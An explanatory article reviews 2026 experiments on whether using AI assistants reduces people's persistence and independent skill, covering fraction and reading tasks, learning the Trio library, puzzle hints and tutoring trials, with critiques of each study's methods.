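People who have just worked with an assistant sometimes do worse on their own than people who never had one. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested this in three online experiments with 1,222 people (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026). In each experiment, half or slightly more of the participants could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of problems. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone.

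| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions, better controls | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues give 73% instead of 74% on their project's website. Either way, the first gap is probably too large, because the screening for basic fraction skills probably left more weak participants in the AI group. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with GPT-5 could pass by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it.

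A difference like that could explain most of the gap. Suppose the researchers had also removed 26% of the AI group, and the extra people removed had solved only 10% of the final problems on average. The rest of the AI group would then have solved about 72% of the problems, almost as many as the group without AI.

The second experiment avoided this problem by testing everyone on three easy fractions before the AI was available. It excluded similar shares of both groups. The gap in problems solved shrank to six points but was still statistically significant (p = 0.019).

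Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that people had become less willing to persist. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers were not penalized. Skipping clearly rose in the first and third experiments, but the rise in the second, from 7% to 10%, could be due to chance. In all three, the increase in skipping was about half the gap in problems solved, so giving up may account for much of the lower scores.

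The experiments can't show whether people lost a skill or missed a chance to practise it. The group without AI had just worked through a series of similar problems, with the right answer shown after each mistake, while many people in the AI group had copied answers. A third group that spent the same ten minutes on something unrelated would help separate the two explanations. If it scored as low as the AI group, the AI group's low scores would be mainly due to missed practice.

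People may also have been annoyed at losing a helpful tool, in which case they might do better after a break. The researchers tested everyone immediately after about 10 to 15 minutes of work, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts or what happens after months of daily use. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer support agents who had used an assistant at work were still more productive when it was unavailable than they had been before using it.

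### Learning an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested people on more realistic work. The researchers recruited 52 mostly junior software developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once. The developers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and about half of them, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that could write the correct code. All of them knew a quiz would follow, but the researchers also encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

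The developers who had used AI scored 50% on the quiz, which they took without it, and the others scored 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the higher score, though Anthropic's summary of the trial calls it "17% lower". The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time it saved.

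The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. Developers without AI ran into more errors while they worked, and the researchers think fixing these taught them to debug. An assistant that prevents errors may therefore remove practice in fixing them.

The researchers watched recordings of the AI group and sorted its members by how they had used the assistant.

| Style of use | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the task |
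|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Left all the code to the AI | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with one or two questions, then left all the code to the AI | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had the AI find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, close to the group without AI, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 33%. The seven who asked only about concepts were also slightly faster than the average developer without AI. The assistant seems to have saved them a little time without reducing how much they learned.

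The table doesn't show that changing style would raise anyone's score. The researchers didn't assign the styles, some rows describe only two or three people, and a developer who understands the library quickly can ask better questions about it. The people who had the AI find and fix errors were the slowest and scored lowest, perhaps because they were struggling from the start.

In the second version of the fraction experiment, people who said they had used GPT-5 mainly for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had used it for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group that never had access to it. People who had access but chose not to use it solved 89%, 12 points more than the group without access. Both of these groups had worked alone, so the difference between them probably reflects what kind of person turns down help. Some of the difference between people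 who asked for hints and people who asked for answers may have the same cause.

### Help that leaves room for practice

*The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the kind of help matters by randomly assigning it to 132 people who solved puzzles about the order of six objects. When people asked for help, a simulated assistant that was always right revealed the position of one object in one group and of three objects in another. A third group had no assistant.

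More generous help did no measurable harm on average. People who could see three positions did better while they had the assistant, and about as well as the group without help once it was gone. People who could see only one position gained nothing while they had help and seemed to do worse afterwards, though the evidence for that decline is weak (p = 0.08). Making an assistant less informative is therefore not a reliable way to protect learning.

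How often people asked for help may matter more. Those who asked on more than 40% of the puzzles later took much longer and placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly on average, compared with 4.99 for people of similar initial ability who had never asked. People who asked less often did about as well as similar people who had never asked. But people chose how often to ask, and matching them on their first scores can't remove every difference between them. Less able participants also rated their ability higher when help was available, which may have made practice seem less necessary.

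Real tutoring trials suggest that people learn more when they do the work themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 high-school students. A plain GPT-4 tutor, which could do the exercises for them, raised their scores on maths practice by 48% but lowered their scores by 17% on a later exam taken without it. According to Liu and colleagues, a version that guided students more carefully avoided part of this harm. In another trial, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy, writing the responses themselves while an AI evaluated and guided them. Their skills improved by about one standard deviation on most measures.

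People can keep using a skill they have learned when an assistant is available. *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, August 2026) reports a trial of 1,053 first-year students who wrote advice for a university shop. Some had first learned to explain why a plan should work and what would prove it wrong. They still reasoned this way when they could use ChatGPT with GPT-4o, though the researchers had told them to apply what they had learned. The training did not improve their marks, while access to ChatGPT without the training raised the average mark from about 2.1 to 2.9 on a five-point scale.

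### How much skill a user still needs

Tests taken without the assistant measure what people have learned. A lower score matters little to a shop manager who needs one spreadsheet formula a month, but it could be serious for a student who needs fractions to learn algebra.

Even someone who will always have an assistant needs enough skill to notice when it is wrong. Suppose a coding agent leaves a silent defect in 20 of 1,000 tasks. At the rates in *Looks Fine to Me*, a beginner would miss about 17 of them and an advanced programmer about nine. Whether preventing those eight errors justifies years of practice depends on how much harm they would do and whether someone else could check the work.

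The debugging result in Shen and Tamkin's trial matters more than the overall quiz score because someone can look up a forgotten command but may not know to look for an error they can't recognise. However, participants took the quiz without the assistant, and a person who can't find an error alone might find it by asking the assistant the right question. Researchers could test this in conditions closer to real use by training one group with AI and another without, then giving both the same assistant, planting errors in the code it writes and counting how many each group catches.
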